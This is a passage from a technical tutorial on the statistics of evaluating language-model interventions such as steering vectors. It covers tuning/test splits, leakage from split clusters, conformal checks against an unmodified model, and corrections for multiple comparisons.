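| Sexual orientation | −0.100 | −0.093 | −0.135 |
| Race and ethnicity | +0.062 | −0.192 | −0.192 |

The oracle column shows the results a researcher would report after tuning on the test items. It averages −0.18, compared with −0.17 for the selected settings and −0.03 for the defaults, so most of the improvement from selection held up on the evaluation half. The selected and oracle figures are identical in four categories, but only the selected figures are free of selection bias, provided that the evaluation half was not used to choose the settings. Li and colleagues are not entirely clear about whether it was. They describe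 choosing the setting on the fit half in their protocol, but say in their discussion of the results that they selected on held-out templates. The selected setting falls short of the oracle in three categories, which suggests that they did not use the evaluation half to choose it.

A held-out half protects against a lucky result, but not against a badly chosen objective. For disability status, the share of stereotyped answers fell by at least 0.67. Since a share cannot exceed 1, it ended at 0.33 or lower, which means the model gave the opposite answer more often. The procedure rewarded any decrease, even one that went well past neutral. Li and colleagues warn that a lower signed score does not mean less absolute bias.

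### What leaks when a cluster is split

Suppose the researcher separates answers instead of prompts. They choose the best of the 20 settings using ten answers per arm to each of the 79 prompts, then test it on ten fresh answers per arm to the same prompts. The fresh answers have new sampling noise, but a setting that happened to suit these prompts still suits them. The variance that produced the selection bias was 0.04 from the prompts and 0.03 from sampling, so four sevenths of the bias remains. A chosen setting with no real effect would still appear to lower agreement by 0.032 on average, and the paired t-test would give a significant reduction in about 15% of experiments instead of the intended 2.5%.

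Splitting paraphrases of a claim between the tuning and test sets causes less leakage than using identical prompts in both. The amount depends on how similarly the intervention affects two wordings of the same claim. If the claim accounts for three quarters of the variance in the effect and the wording for the rest, and every claim has one wording in each set, the bias is 0.024. If only half of the test prompts have a paraphrase among the tuning prompts, the bias is 0.012.

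Training a model on the tuning prompts can leak more information about them into the intervention than using them to choose between 20 settings. A model fine-tuned to reject the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will probably also reject rewordings of that claim, even if the training taught it nothing about other false claims. A test set full of such rewordings would then measure how well the model remembers the claims it was trained on.

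A split therefore has to keep each cluster whole, whether the cluster is a single prompt with all its samples, a family of paraphrases or all the items from one template. Li and colleagues split BBQ by template because the same template produces both ambiguous and unambiguous versions of a question, and splitting by item would have put closely related items on both sides.

### When the data suggest the hypothesis

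Sometimes researchers use the data to choose which claim to test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, search for changes that nobody thought to measure. Their software groups prompts by topic and divides each group into a construction set and a validation set, keeping all the answers to a prompt in the same set. GPT-5 reads 20 construction-set answers from each version of the model and writes a short description of how they differ. A second language model sees this description and one answer at a time from the validation set, without being told which version wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the original model as described. The description passes if these ratings separate the two versions better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

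One of their interventions was reasoning distillation, which trained Llama 3.1 8B on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. On 135 groups of prompts from Anthropic's Persona dataset, an average of 108 of the 135 descriptions passed over three runs. Another intervention trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. GPT-5 again wrote 135 descriptions for the same dataset, and none passed. Some may have been true but too subtle to confirm with 400 ratings per description. Without the validation set, however, Pope and colleagues could not have told which of the 135 plausible side effects were real.

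The split protects against descriptions that fit only quirks of the 20 answers GPT-5 read. Held-out prompts on the same topic cannot show whether a description applies to other topics, so Pope and colleagues also measured how well each description worked on the other groups. For the distilled model on Persona, the ratings put a random pair of answers, one from each version, in the right order 74% of the time within the group and 69% of the time on the other groups.

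Their test still treats individual ratings as independent. This matters little for Persona, where each version answered each prompt once, but in TruthfulQA, another of their datasets, each version answered only 817 questions, each between 20 and 100 times. The split doesn't correct for these repeated answers. A description can also pass the test when parts of it are false. One description of the original Llama model mentioned narrative asides, contradictory claims and occasional support for problematic statements, and the test shows only that the description as a whole helps to tell the versions apart.

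### Selections that are easier to miss

The researcher should also settle the scoring rule and the judge's instructions on the tuning prompts. A judge that rates agreement from 1 to 4 needs a cut-off, and trying three cut-offs on the test prompts is a search through three settings. On one sample of 600 BBQ items, Li and colleagues found that the same intervention changed the rate of stereotyped answers by −0.067, 0 or +0.014. The result depended on whether they scored each answer option by the average log-probability of its tokens (the pieces of text that the model reads and writes), by the sum, or by the first token alone.

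A more damaging habit is to keep only the prompts on which the intervention seemed to work. If the average effect is zero and the differences are normally distributed with the running example's variance, the prompts on which agreement fell show an average drop of 0.21. Fresh answers to those prompts would still show an average drop of 0.12. That second drop is real for the prompts that were kept, but it doesn't measure the average effect in the population they came from.

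Ong and colleagues screened their prompts by the steering effect, though in a milder way and for a good reason. They steered three models towards one behaviour at a time, such as refusal or conciseness, and measured the effect on 67 behaviours using six sets of 16 prompts. For each prompt they sampled four answers at each of five strengths and fitted a line through the scores. They ran a t-test on the 96 slopes, so the prompt was the unit of analysis. They included a candidate set of prompts only if steering a behaviour changed that behaviour's score on the set, and changed it at least 1.5 times as much as any other behaviour's score.

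The screen protects against prompts on which a behaviour has no chance to appear. For example, a steering vector for refusal may look useless if every prompt asks for a recipe. The 1.5 rule uses side effects from a trial run, but it rejects sets where they are relatively large, so it should make side effects look rarer. Ong and colleagues still found them in 33 to 50% of the pairs they tested, which makes their claim that side effects are common more convincing. But the study cannot show how often steering succeeds on prompts in general, because it excluded sets on which steering failed. The screen biases the results less than prompt-by-prompt filtering would, because Ong and colleagues accepted or rejected whole sets, and took the 16 prompts at regular intervals from a longer list before generating any answers.

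Screening behaviours can change a study's conclusion even when the screen uses no steered answers. Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects from the unsteered model, and measured success by the rank correlation between forecast and observed effects. Before making any forecasts, they decided to include in their main results only behaviours that a probe, a simple linear predictor applied to the model's activations, could recognise reliably in unsteered text. On these behaviours, the method scored 0.354 for new steering vectors on Gemma-3-4B, compared with 0.262 for a baseline that predicts each behaviour's average response. On all 67 behaviours, the baseline did better, scoring 0.257 to the method's 0.221. The screen did not use the forecasts, so luck in the selection does not explain the reversal. The two results describe different populations of behaviours, and Ong and colleagues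 publish both.

Separate test prompts do not prevent the selection caused by parse failures, because answers are lost after the prompts are split. Suppose the parser finds no verdict in 10% of the steered model's answers, and 22% of the rest agree with the false claim. The unmodified model's rate is 0.30, so the measured effect is −0.08. The true effect would be −0.002 if all the unreadable answers were agreements and −0.102 if none were. The researcher should decide beforehand how to count unreadable answers and report their number in each arm.

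BBQ has a similar problem when steering makes a model choose "cannot be determined". In six categories, this happened on 20.8% of 1,500 items whose context settled the answer. One of BBQ's two scores excludes such answers, so it scores the steered model on a different set of questions. In one comparison, steering appeared to worsen this score from 0.029 to 0.115. When Li and colleagues reweighted the question templates to their original proportions among answered items, the steered score fell to 0.068. About 55% of the apparent deterioration therefore came from a change in which templates the model answered. They caution that the correction does not account for changes within a template.

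The pairs of prompts used to build a steering vector belong to the tuning set as well. Ong and colleagues use about 50 pairs for each vector. Write the difference in activations for pair $i$ as $g_i = \mu + e_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all pairs and $e_i$ is peculiar to that pair. The vector $v$, before scaling, is the average of $n$ such differences. If the $e_i$ are independent with mean zero, the average overlap between the vector and a pair's own difference is

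$$\mathrm{E}[v \cdot g_i] = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{E}\lVert e_i\rVert^2}{n}$$

for a pair that helped to build it, and only $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ for a new pair. If the peculiar part has ten times the squared length of the common part, 50 pairs give an excess of 20%. A test on the training pairs may therefore exaggerate what the vector does to new prompts.

### Uncertainty about the fitted vector

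Clean test prompts give a valid standard error for the vector the researcher tested, but different training pairs would have produced a different vector. Resampling test prompts cannot measure that variation, because every resample uses the same vector. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, "cannot be determined" answers increased in all 100 versions of the evaluation set (the original and 99 resamples), while the change in preference was positive in only 67. They held the steering direction fixed throughout and say that the resampling leaves out variability in how they built it.

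Whether this matters depends on the claim. A company that will deploy one particular vector needs only the uncertainty from the test prompts, which is 0.024 in the running example. A paper claiming that its method of building vectors lowers agreement also needs to know how much the vectors differ. If the true effects of vectors built from different training pairs had a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error for the method, based on a single vector, would be

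$$\sqrt{0.024^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 0.038.$$

More test prompts could never reduce this below 0.03. The researcher would have to build several vectors from separate sets of pairs and test them all.

Repeating more of the procedure can reveal variation that a single run cannot show. When Pope and colleagues examined a model with ten edited facts, an average of 41 of 135 descriptions passed on Persona over three runs. The standard deviation between runs was 12, compared with 2.5 for the distilled model.

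### One fixed split or cross-fitting

When there are few prompts, holding some back can leave too few for a precise test. With 40 prompts split into halves, the 20 test prompts give a standard error of 0.059, which is too large to establish an effect of 0.08. Cross-fitting uses every prompt both to choose a setting and to test one, but never tests a setting on the prompts used to choose it. The researcher divides the prompts into, say, five groups of eight, chooses a setting on 32 prompts and tests it on the other eight, then repeats this until each group has been the test group once. The 40 differences together give a standard error of about 0.042, and each setting is chosen using 32 prompts instead of 20.

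However, the five rounds may produce five different settings, so the result describes the search procedure rather than any one setting. The researcher chooses the final setting using all 40 prompts and does not test it separately.

The rounds are also not independent, because the prompts used to test one setting are also used to choose another. With two groups and 20 useless settings whose errors are independent, an ordinary t-test on the combined differences would reject the null hypothesis in about 8% of experiments instead of 5%.

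Cross-fitting also requires a program to make every choice from scratch in each round. A researcher who reads the answers to all 40 prompts and then improves the scoring rule has tuned on the whole data set. Ong and colleagues disclose a related problem in their forecasting study. They held out one behaviour at a time and used only the others to choose the method's single adjustable number, so no behaviour influenced its own forecast. But they introduced this tuning after a version with a fixed number had performed worse than a simpler method in both comparisons on Gemma-3-12B. The held-out results had therefore influenced the decision to tune, and rearranging the rounds cannot undo that. They later tuned a setting in the simpler method as well, and their own method still performed better.

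In the running example, cross-fitting the 201 tuning and test prompts would lower the standard error from 0.024 to about 0.019. That gain is too small to justify giving up a clean test of one particular vector, so the fixed split is better. With 40 prompts, a test using the fixed split would probably miss the effect, so cross-fitting is worth the complications if the whole search can run automatically.

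## Conformal checks on the same experiment

The analysis has not yet used the 99 calibration prompts. The researcher uses them to measure how much the unmodified model's answers differ when it answers the same prompt twice, then checks whether the modified model's answers differ from the unmodified model's by more. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, makes this comparison exact without assuming a normal distribution.

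### Ranking a new score among 99 others

The method starts with a score that is larger for more unusual cases. The "split" version uses one part of the data to develop the score and a separate part, the calibration set, to supply reference scores. Almost any formula for the score will do if the researcher fixes it without looking at the calibration set. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives two standard choices. The score is the distance between the prediction and the truth when a program predicts a quantity, and one minus the probability the program gave the correct label when it predicts a label.

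Suppose there are 99 calibration scores and one new score, and all 100 are exchangeable, so that their joint distribution would be the same in any order. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has exactly a 10% chance of exceeding the 90th smallest calibration score, which makes that score the 10% threshold. In general, with $n$ calibration scores and an error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $T$ is the calibration score with rank $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, and

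$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(S_{\text{new}} \le T) \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The same ranking gives a conformal p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}.$$

With 99 calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which a score gets when it is above all the others. If the scores are exchangeable, the chance of a p-value at or below any level $t$ is at most $t$.

This guarantee is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that a researcher with an unlucky calibration set can get too many false positives every time they use it. With 99 calibration prompts, the true false-positive rate at the 10% threshold has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across calibration sets, and it is above 15% for about 6% of them. Marques F. calculates that 128 calibration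 prompts are needed to be 95% sure that the true rate is within 5 percentage points of the target, and 3,448 to be 95% sure that it is within one point. Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 99 prompts, their simplest correction raises a p-value of 0.01 to about 0.045.

### Comparing the unmodified model with itself

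For each calibration prompt, the researcher draws two separate batches of ten answers from the unmodified model and takes the absolute difference between their agreement rates as the score. For each test prompt, the score is the absolute difference between the agreement rates of the modified and unmodified batches, $|d_i|$. The t-test already requires the test answers, but the calibration prompts require another 1,980 answers.

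Under the sharp null, a modified batch is equivalent to a second unmodified one. If the researcher also assigned prompts to the two sets at random, all 221 scores are exchangeable. If the test prompts then tend to have higher scores, that is evidence against the sharp null.

The calibration and test comparisons must match in everything except the intervention. Drawing only ten unmodified answers per calibration prompt and comparing five with five would require fewer answers, but it would raise the sampling variance of each difference from 0.03 to 0.06. The calibration scores would then be too large, and real changes would look ordinary. The researcher should also mix the requests for all the batches in the same runs, so that differences between runs can't be mistaken for an effect of steering.

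### Why the count varies so much

The simplest joint test counts how many of the 122 test prompts score above the 10% threshold. Under the sharp null, the expected count is 12.2. Its standard deviation is about 4.9, rather than the 3.3 the binomial formula gives for independent results, because every test prompt is compared with the same 99 calibration scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if the calibration set contains unusually many low scores, all the p-values are likely to be too small.

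*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) describes the dependence between test prompts as a Pólya urn. The urn starts with 100 balls, ten marked "above the threshold" and 90 marked "below". Each test prompt corresponds to drawing a ball and returning it with another of the same kind. The first prompt has a 10% chance of being above the threshold. If it is, the second prompt's chance rises to 11/101, or 10.9%, because the first result suggests that the threshold is low.

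Bates and colleagues show that any two of these results have a correlation of $1/(n+2)$, which is 1/101 here. The correlation is small, but because it applies to every pair, the usual design effect for 122 observations is $1 + 121/101 = 2.20$. This raises the variance from 10.98 to 24.1 and the standard deviation to 4.9. Marques F. derives the full distribution of the count, which is beta-binomial. Under this distribution, a count of 22 or more occurs in about 4% of experiments, so the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level is 22. The binomial formula would give a cut-off of 19, which the count reaches in about 11% of experiments where the intervention does nothing.

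Fisher's method, which combines p-values by adding their logarithms, fails for the same reason. Bates and colleagues calculate that a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of 20.5% when there are three times as many test points as calibration points. Their large-sample formula gives about 14% for 122 test prompts and 99 calibration prompts.

The rank-sum test uses all the scores instead of one threshold. It ranks all 221 together and adds up the ranks of the test prompts. This is equivalent to averaging the conformal p-values, as Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023) show in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*. Under the sharp null, the average for 122 prompts has a mean of 0.505 and a standard deviation of 0.039, compared with 0.026 if the p-values were independent. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal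 Prediction*, avoid this dependence by giving each test point its own batch of reference data. Here that would leave most of the test prompts unused, since 99 calibration prompts make only nine batches of 11. The rank-sum test doesn't need separate batches because its null distribution accounts for the shared calibration set.

The researcher can simulate the null distribution of any other statistic based on ranks. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the fact that only the ranks matter, so random numbers can replace the scores. The researcher draws 221 random numbers, labels 99 as calibration and 122 as test, and computes the statistic. Repeating this many times gives the null distribution, which is the same for any prompts and any score.

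Identifying which individual prompts changed is much harder. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items, remains valid despite the dependence. But with that share limited to 10%, 122 test prompts and a smallest p-value of 0.01, the procedure flags either no prompts or at least 13, so it can't single out a change confined to a few. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) also warns that the size of the calibration set becomes a severe constraint when real anomalies are rare.

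### Ties with ten samples

The agreement rates of two batches of ten can differ only by a multiple of 0.1, so the score has 11 possible values. If the unmodified agreement rates follow a beta distribution with the running example's mean and variance, about 31% of calibration prompts score 0, 35% score 0.1, 19% score 0.2, 9% score 0.3 and 5% score 0.4 or more.

The 90th smallest calibration score is then usually 0.3, so a test prompt has to score at least 0.4 to exceed it. This happens about 5.4% of the time under the sharp null, so the expected count is 6.5 instead of 12.2. The p-values remain valid because the formula counts tied calibration scores as if they were larger. But the count still has to reach 22, so the test will miss many real effects.

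Breaking ties at random removes this loss. The researcher adds an independent random number between 0 and 0.1 to each of the 221 scores, which leaves the order of unequal scores unchanged. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) similarly moved each of a judge model's confidence ratings at random by up to 0.01, because the ratings clustered on a few values. The result can depend on the random numbers, so the researcher should fix the seed beforehand.

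Another option is to keep the ties, give tied scores their average rank, and repeatedly shuffle the labels "calibration" and "test" among the 221 scores. This gives an exact null distribution for the rank sum.

Researchers can first test either version on the tuning prompts, using unmodified answers on both sides. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a mismatch between simulated and observed average coverage probably indicates a programming error.

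### Why 990 answers are not 990 calibration points

Sometimes each answer gets its own score, such as a judge's rating of how misleading it is. Ten answers to each of the 99 calibration prompts give 990 scores. Setting $n = 990$ would ignore the clustering by prompt and lower the smallest possible p-value from 0.01 to about 0.001.

That precision is false because the answers are not exchangeable with an answer to a new prompt. In the extreme case where all ten answers to a prompt get the same score, the 990 scores contain only 99 distinct values. An answer to a new prompt then has a 1% chance of exceeding them all, but the formula would give a p-value of 0.001.

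Larger p-values are less affected. In that same extreme case, the pooled 10% threshold is still correct for a single new answer, but a count over many test answers is unreliable. Suppose the researcher counts how many of the test prompts' 1,220 modified answers exceed the threshold, and exceeding it has an intraclass correlation of 0.286, the same as agreement in the unmodified arm. The count then has a standard deviation of about 30, but treating all the answers as exchangeable gives about 16. A nominal 5% test that uses the smaller value would reject in nearly 20% of experiments in which the intervention did nothing.

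One remedy is to compute a single score per prompt, as the batch comparison does. Another is to keep one of each prompt's ten answers, chosen at random.

Hierarchical conformal prediction keeps all the answers. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, assume only that the groups are exchangeable with one another and that the observations within each group are exchangeable. For $G$ calibration prompts, of which prompt $k$ has $N_k$ answers, each answer gets the weight

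$$\frac{1}{(G+1)\,N_k},$$

and the remaining weight of $1/(G+1)$ goes to an imaginary score of infinity, which stands for the new prompt. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$. Every prompt has the same total weight, however many answers it has.

In the running example, each of the 990 answers has a weight of 1/1000 and infinity has a weight of 1/100. The 10% threshold is the 900th smallest score, while naive pooling would use the 892nd. With these weights, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, the same as with one score per prompt. Lee and colleagues prove that an answer to a new prompt falls at or below the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and, if there are no ties, at most $1-\alpha+2/(G+1)$. For a 10% error rate, these bounds are 90% and 92%.

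The guarantee covers one new answer to one new prompt. It does not make the ten answers to a test prompt independent, so a count over all the test answers still needs a cluster-level analysis. The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts, so coverage could be nearly complete on most prompts and poor on the rest. For repeated measurements, Lee and colleagues offer a variant that limits this unevenness, but it gives wider prediction sets when the underlying model is poorly calibrated.

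*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a new group that already has a few observations. The original method can't use those observations, because a group stopped at four observations is not exchangeable with groups of ten. The extension picks a reference group at random, removes it from the calibration set and assigns its size to the new group.

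If four of ten answers to a new prompt are available, the method uses two to adapt the score to that prompt and adds the scores of the other two to the calibration scores. It treats the scores of the six missing answers as infinite. Each of these scores, real or missing, has a weight of 1/792, so infinity has a total weight of 6/792, or 0.8%. The proof assumes that a group's size is unrelated to how its members behave. Fixing $K$ in advance satisfies this assumption, but losing unreadable answers more often on some kinds of prompt violates it. The extension is useful for predicting the next answer to a partly sampled prompt, but a test of an intervention on new prompts doesn't need it.

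### A test result is not a coverage guarantee

When the check is a test, the researcher hopes to find that exchangeability fails. If steering changes the answers, test scores tend to be higher than calibration scores, and the researcher can see this in the count or the rank sum.

The same failure invalidates a prediction about the modified model. About 90% of new prompts should score below a threshold set from the unmodified model's answers, as long as the model stays the same. In the running example, if the differences followed a bell curve, about 29% of the modified model's scores would exceed that threshold, instead of about 10%.

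Even changes that leave a model's weights alone can have large effects on coverage. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied eight small language models on four multiple-choice or classification benchmarks. They calibrated thresholds to produce sets of labels that contained the correct label 90% of the time. They did this under 12 configurations, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures, and then applied every threshold at the configuration with the lowest precision and temperature.

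| Benchmark | Same configuration | Average of the other 11 | Worst of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

These figures are averages over the eight models. On DBpedia-14, average coverage from mismatched thresholds ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another, so a mismatch can also make prediction sets larger than necessary. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the configurations that predicted how harmful a mismatch would be. The audit concerns correct labels, not changes in agreement, but it gives a strong reason not to transfer a threshold from one arm to another, especially since an intervention is often a larger change than a lower temperature.

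Their simplest remedy is to calibrate separately under each configuration and use the largest threshold. This restored the target coverage in nearly every case but made the prediction sets larger. Weighted conformal prediction adjusts for a change in the mix of inputs, assuming that the response to each input stays the same (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Conformal Prediction*). It therefore doesn't address the effect of an intervention, which is meant to change those responses.

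In special cases, the researcher can correct for the change. Emmenegger and colleagues restrict a model to answers that pass a confidence threshold, and choose the threshold using samples from the unrestricted model. They know exactly how the restriction changes the relative probabilities of the answers, so they can reweight the samples. No equally simple rule describes how a steering vector changes these probabilities.

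The direct solution is to calibrate on the modified model. After the main test, the 122 test differences can serve as the reference set for a new prompt. By the ranking argument, the interval from the 6th smallest to the 6th largest difference contains the new prompt's measured difference with probability at least 111/123, or about 90%. In the running example, the interval would be about −0.5 to +0.4.

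This is much wider than the 95% confidence interval for the average effect, −0.13 to −0.03, because it describes individual prompts. *Conformal causal inference for cluster randomized trials* (Wang, Li and Yu, 2024) makes the same distinction for medical trials that randomise whole hospitals or schools. Its prediction interval for a new cluster's effect is not meant to replace the confidence interval for the average. The average is relevant to deciding whether to steer the model in general, while the wider interval is needed to judge what steering will do to a particular prompt.

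### Double uses of the calibration prompts

A researcher who changes the scoring method after looking at the calibration scores has used the calibration prompts twice. Suppose the researcher has 20 unrelated ways to score the answers, all with the same distribution, and keeps the one with the lowest 10% threshold because it seems the most sensitive. That threshold is probably low by luck, and a new unmodified comparison would exceed it about 16% of the time. The expected count on the test prompts would then be about 20 instead of 12.2, even if steering had no effect. Adjusting the judge's instructions until the calibration scores look tidy causes the same problem.

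Removing awkward calibration prompts is just as harmful. If the researcher discards the three highest scores as outliers, 96 remain and the 10% threshold becomes the 88th smallest of the original 99. A new score exceeds it 12% of the time. The error is relatively larger for the most extreme scores. A test score above all 96 remaining scores gets a p-value of about 0.01, but scores that high occur 4% of the time.

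Reporting whichever of the 5%, 10% and 20% thresholds gives the most striking count is a separate mistake, because it amounts to running three tests and picking one result. Magnani and colleagues found too many false positives when they tried several scores and tests on the same data and kept the most appealing outcome. Their own method also uses the data to choose among them, but splits the sample to prevent this bias.

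Some data-dependent choices are legitimate. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states formally that the score may depend on separate training data and on the pooled calibration and test points, provided that shuffling the pooled points leaves it unchanged. A program may therefore pick the scoring rule that gives the fewest ties among all 221 prompts if it can't tell which prompts belong to which set, but it may not pick the rule that gives the lowest scores on the 99. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* describes training a classifier on pooled points sorted into a standard order, so that their original positions can't influence the result.

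You can also use the same calibration scores for several interventions, since each test is still valid on its own. But an unusually low threshold would make all the interventions look effective at once, so five positive results would be weaker evidence than they seem.

### When the check and the t-test disagree

The conformal check tests the sharp null, while the t-test tests the average. Some simple patterns of change show how much their results can differ. The figures assume bell-shaped differences with the running example's sampling noise and random tie-breaking. A count of 22 is significant at the 5% level.

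| True change | Typical t | Expected count above the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 |
| Agreement falls by 0.08 on every prompt | −5.1 | 17 |
| Agreement falls by 0.8 on six test prompts and is unchanged on the others | −1.8 | 18 |
| Effects average zero, with variance 0.04 | 0 | 33 |
| Running example: average −0.08, with variance 0.04 | −3.3 | 35 |

The t-test detects a small, nearly uniform shift much more easily than the count does. The shift can't be exactly uniform, because agreement can't fall by 0.08 on a claim that the model almost never accepts. The count has difficulty because no single prompt changes by much more than sampling noise, and taking the absolute value discards the direction that the changes share. A rank-sum test with the signed drop in agreement as the score does much better, with a typical result about 3.3 standard deviations from its null value. The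 t-test still does better than this because it compares the average difference with zero, the known value when steering does nothing, while the rank-sum test's reference has to be estimated from 99 noisy scores. If only the t-test rejects, the conformal check does not cast doubt on the average effect.

Both tests can miss a large change on a few prompts. In the table's third pattern, the average effect is only −0.04 and the six affected prompts add fewer than six to the count. A better statistic for this pattern is the number of test prompts that score above every calibration prompt. Under the sharp null, its expected value is 1.22 and it is six or more in only 2.7% of experiments. Magnani and colleagues review several ways of combining conformal p-values and conclude that none is best for every pattern. Some work better for a few strong changes and others for many weak ones, so the researcher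 has to decide beforehand which pattern matters.

The t-test and the conformal checks disagree most clearly when the effects on different prompts cancel out. If the effects average zero with a variance of 0.04, the t-test rejects at its usual 5% rate, while the count usually exceeds 22. The average conformal p-value falls to about 0.36, more than three standard deviations below its null value. The researcher would be wrong to report either that steering had no effect or that it reduced agreement. Some of the highest-scoring prompts will have scored highly through sampling noise alone, so the researcher can draw fresh answers to them to find out which ones changed.

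In the running example, both tests will usually reject, but for different reasons. If the average effect were 0 instead of −0.08 and the effect variance stayed the same, the expected count would fall only from 35 to 33. The count therefore mostly reflects how much the effect varies between prompts and is weak evidence that the average fell.

### Why agreement is not replication

The two analyses use the same 122 test prompts, the same answers and the same scorer. If those prompts are unusually easy to steer, both results will be too strong. If the scorer mistakes longer answers for disagreement, that error will affect both results. The 99 calibration prompts can't correct either problem, because the modified model didn't answer them. A replication needs new prompts, answered in both arms.

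Running both tests also gives the researcher two chances of a false positive. With the absolute difference as the score, the two results are almost unrelated when the intervention does nothing. If each test has a false-positive rate of 5%, at least one will then reject close to 10% of the time. With the signed difference as the score, a one-sided t-test and a rank-sum test more often reject on the same data, and the combined rate is about 8%. The researcher can keep the false-positive rate at 5% by testing each at a stricter level, or by naming the t-test beforehand as the only test of the claim and reporting the conformal check as a description of how the changes are spread across prompts.

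## Which comparisons share one error rate

Most intervention studies run far more than two tests. Measuring three behaviours at four steering strengths and two layers in two models gives 48 comparisons with the unmodified model. The count doubles to 96 with a second judge, to 192 with a control arm steered in a random direction, and to 384 with the prompts split into two subjects. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), which tests whether text that a model has merely read can sway its decisions, has 72 tests in one part of its analysis.

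If five tests are independent and all five null hypotheses are true, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23.$$

If the intervention has no effect, 72 independent tests at the 5% level have a 97.5% chance of producing at least one false positive. Tests on the same prompts are usually correlated, so their false positives tend to occur together. With five tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 18% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and about 10% if the correlation is 0.9. The average number of false positives among the five is 0.25 whatever the correlation.

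### Three procedures on four p-values

A comparison family is the set of tests over which a researcher controls one error rate. The family-wise error rate is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis in the family. The false discovery rate is the average share of rejected null hypotheses that are true, counted as zero when none are rejected. If every null hypothesis is true, any rejection makes that share 100%, so the two rates are equal. Otherwise, controlling the false discovery rate is less strict than controlling the family-wise error rate.

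Suppose we test steering on four behaviours and get p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.041. Each procedure below uses a target error rate of 5%.

- Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, 0.0125.
- Holm starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/4. If it passes, the next faces 0.05/3, then 0.05/2, then 0.05. The procedure stops at the first failure, and nothing after that counts as rejected.
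- Benjamini–Hochberg compares the p-value of rank $i$ with $0.05 \times i/4$. It finds the highest rank that passes and rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values, even any that missed their own threshold.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
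| 0.041 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Bonferroni and Holm reject only the first hypothesis. Holm stops at 0.020 because it is above 0.0167, so it never compares 0.041 with 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg rejects all four.

Holm and Bonferroni both control the family-wise error rate, and Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni. To see why Holm keeps the rate at or below 5%, suppose $m_0$ of the nulls are true. Just before Holm first rejects a true null, at least $m_0$ hypotheses remain, so the threshold at that step is at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any true null has a p-value that small is at most 5%, however the tests are correlated.

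Software often reports adjusted p-values, which the reader compares directly with 0.05. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) describes the Holm version for a family of four. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 4, the next by 3 and so on, and raises any result smaller than the one before it to match. Here that gives 0.016, 0.060, 0.060 and 0.060. The last value gives little information about the fourth behaviour, because it was raised to match the second behaviour's value.

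After Holm, the author can say that steering changed the first behaviour, because the procedure leads to one or more false claims in at most 5% of experiments. The other three behaviours remain unresolved, so the author can't say that steering left them unchanged. After Benjamini–Hochberg, the author can list all four as probable changes. Over many such experiments, an average of at most 5% of the listed changes are false. That limit doesn't apply to each entry separately, and the fourth is weaker support for a main claim than the first.

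With false discovery rate control, a result can also pass or fail depending on what else is on the list. If one behaviour has a p-value of 0.04 and another has 0.6, Benjamini–Hochberg rejects neither null hypothesis, because 0.04 is above the threshold of 0.025. If the list also includes eight effects with p-values of practically zero, 0.04 ranks 9th of 10 and passes, because its threshold rises to 0.045. Holm still compares it with 0.025. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore best suited to screening many candidates for follow-up, as in Pope and colleagues' search through 135 descriptions of side effects.

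### Using the correlation between tests

Bonferroni and Holm guard against the worst possible correlation between tests, so they are stricter than necessary when false positives tend to occur together. The maximum-statistic method estimates the correlation by resampling whole prompts. For example, if the researcher scores the 122 test prompts for five behaviours, each prompt has five differences between the same two arms.

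1. Compute a t-statistic for each behaviour.
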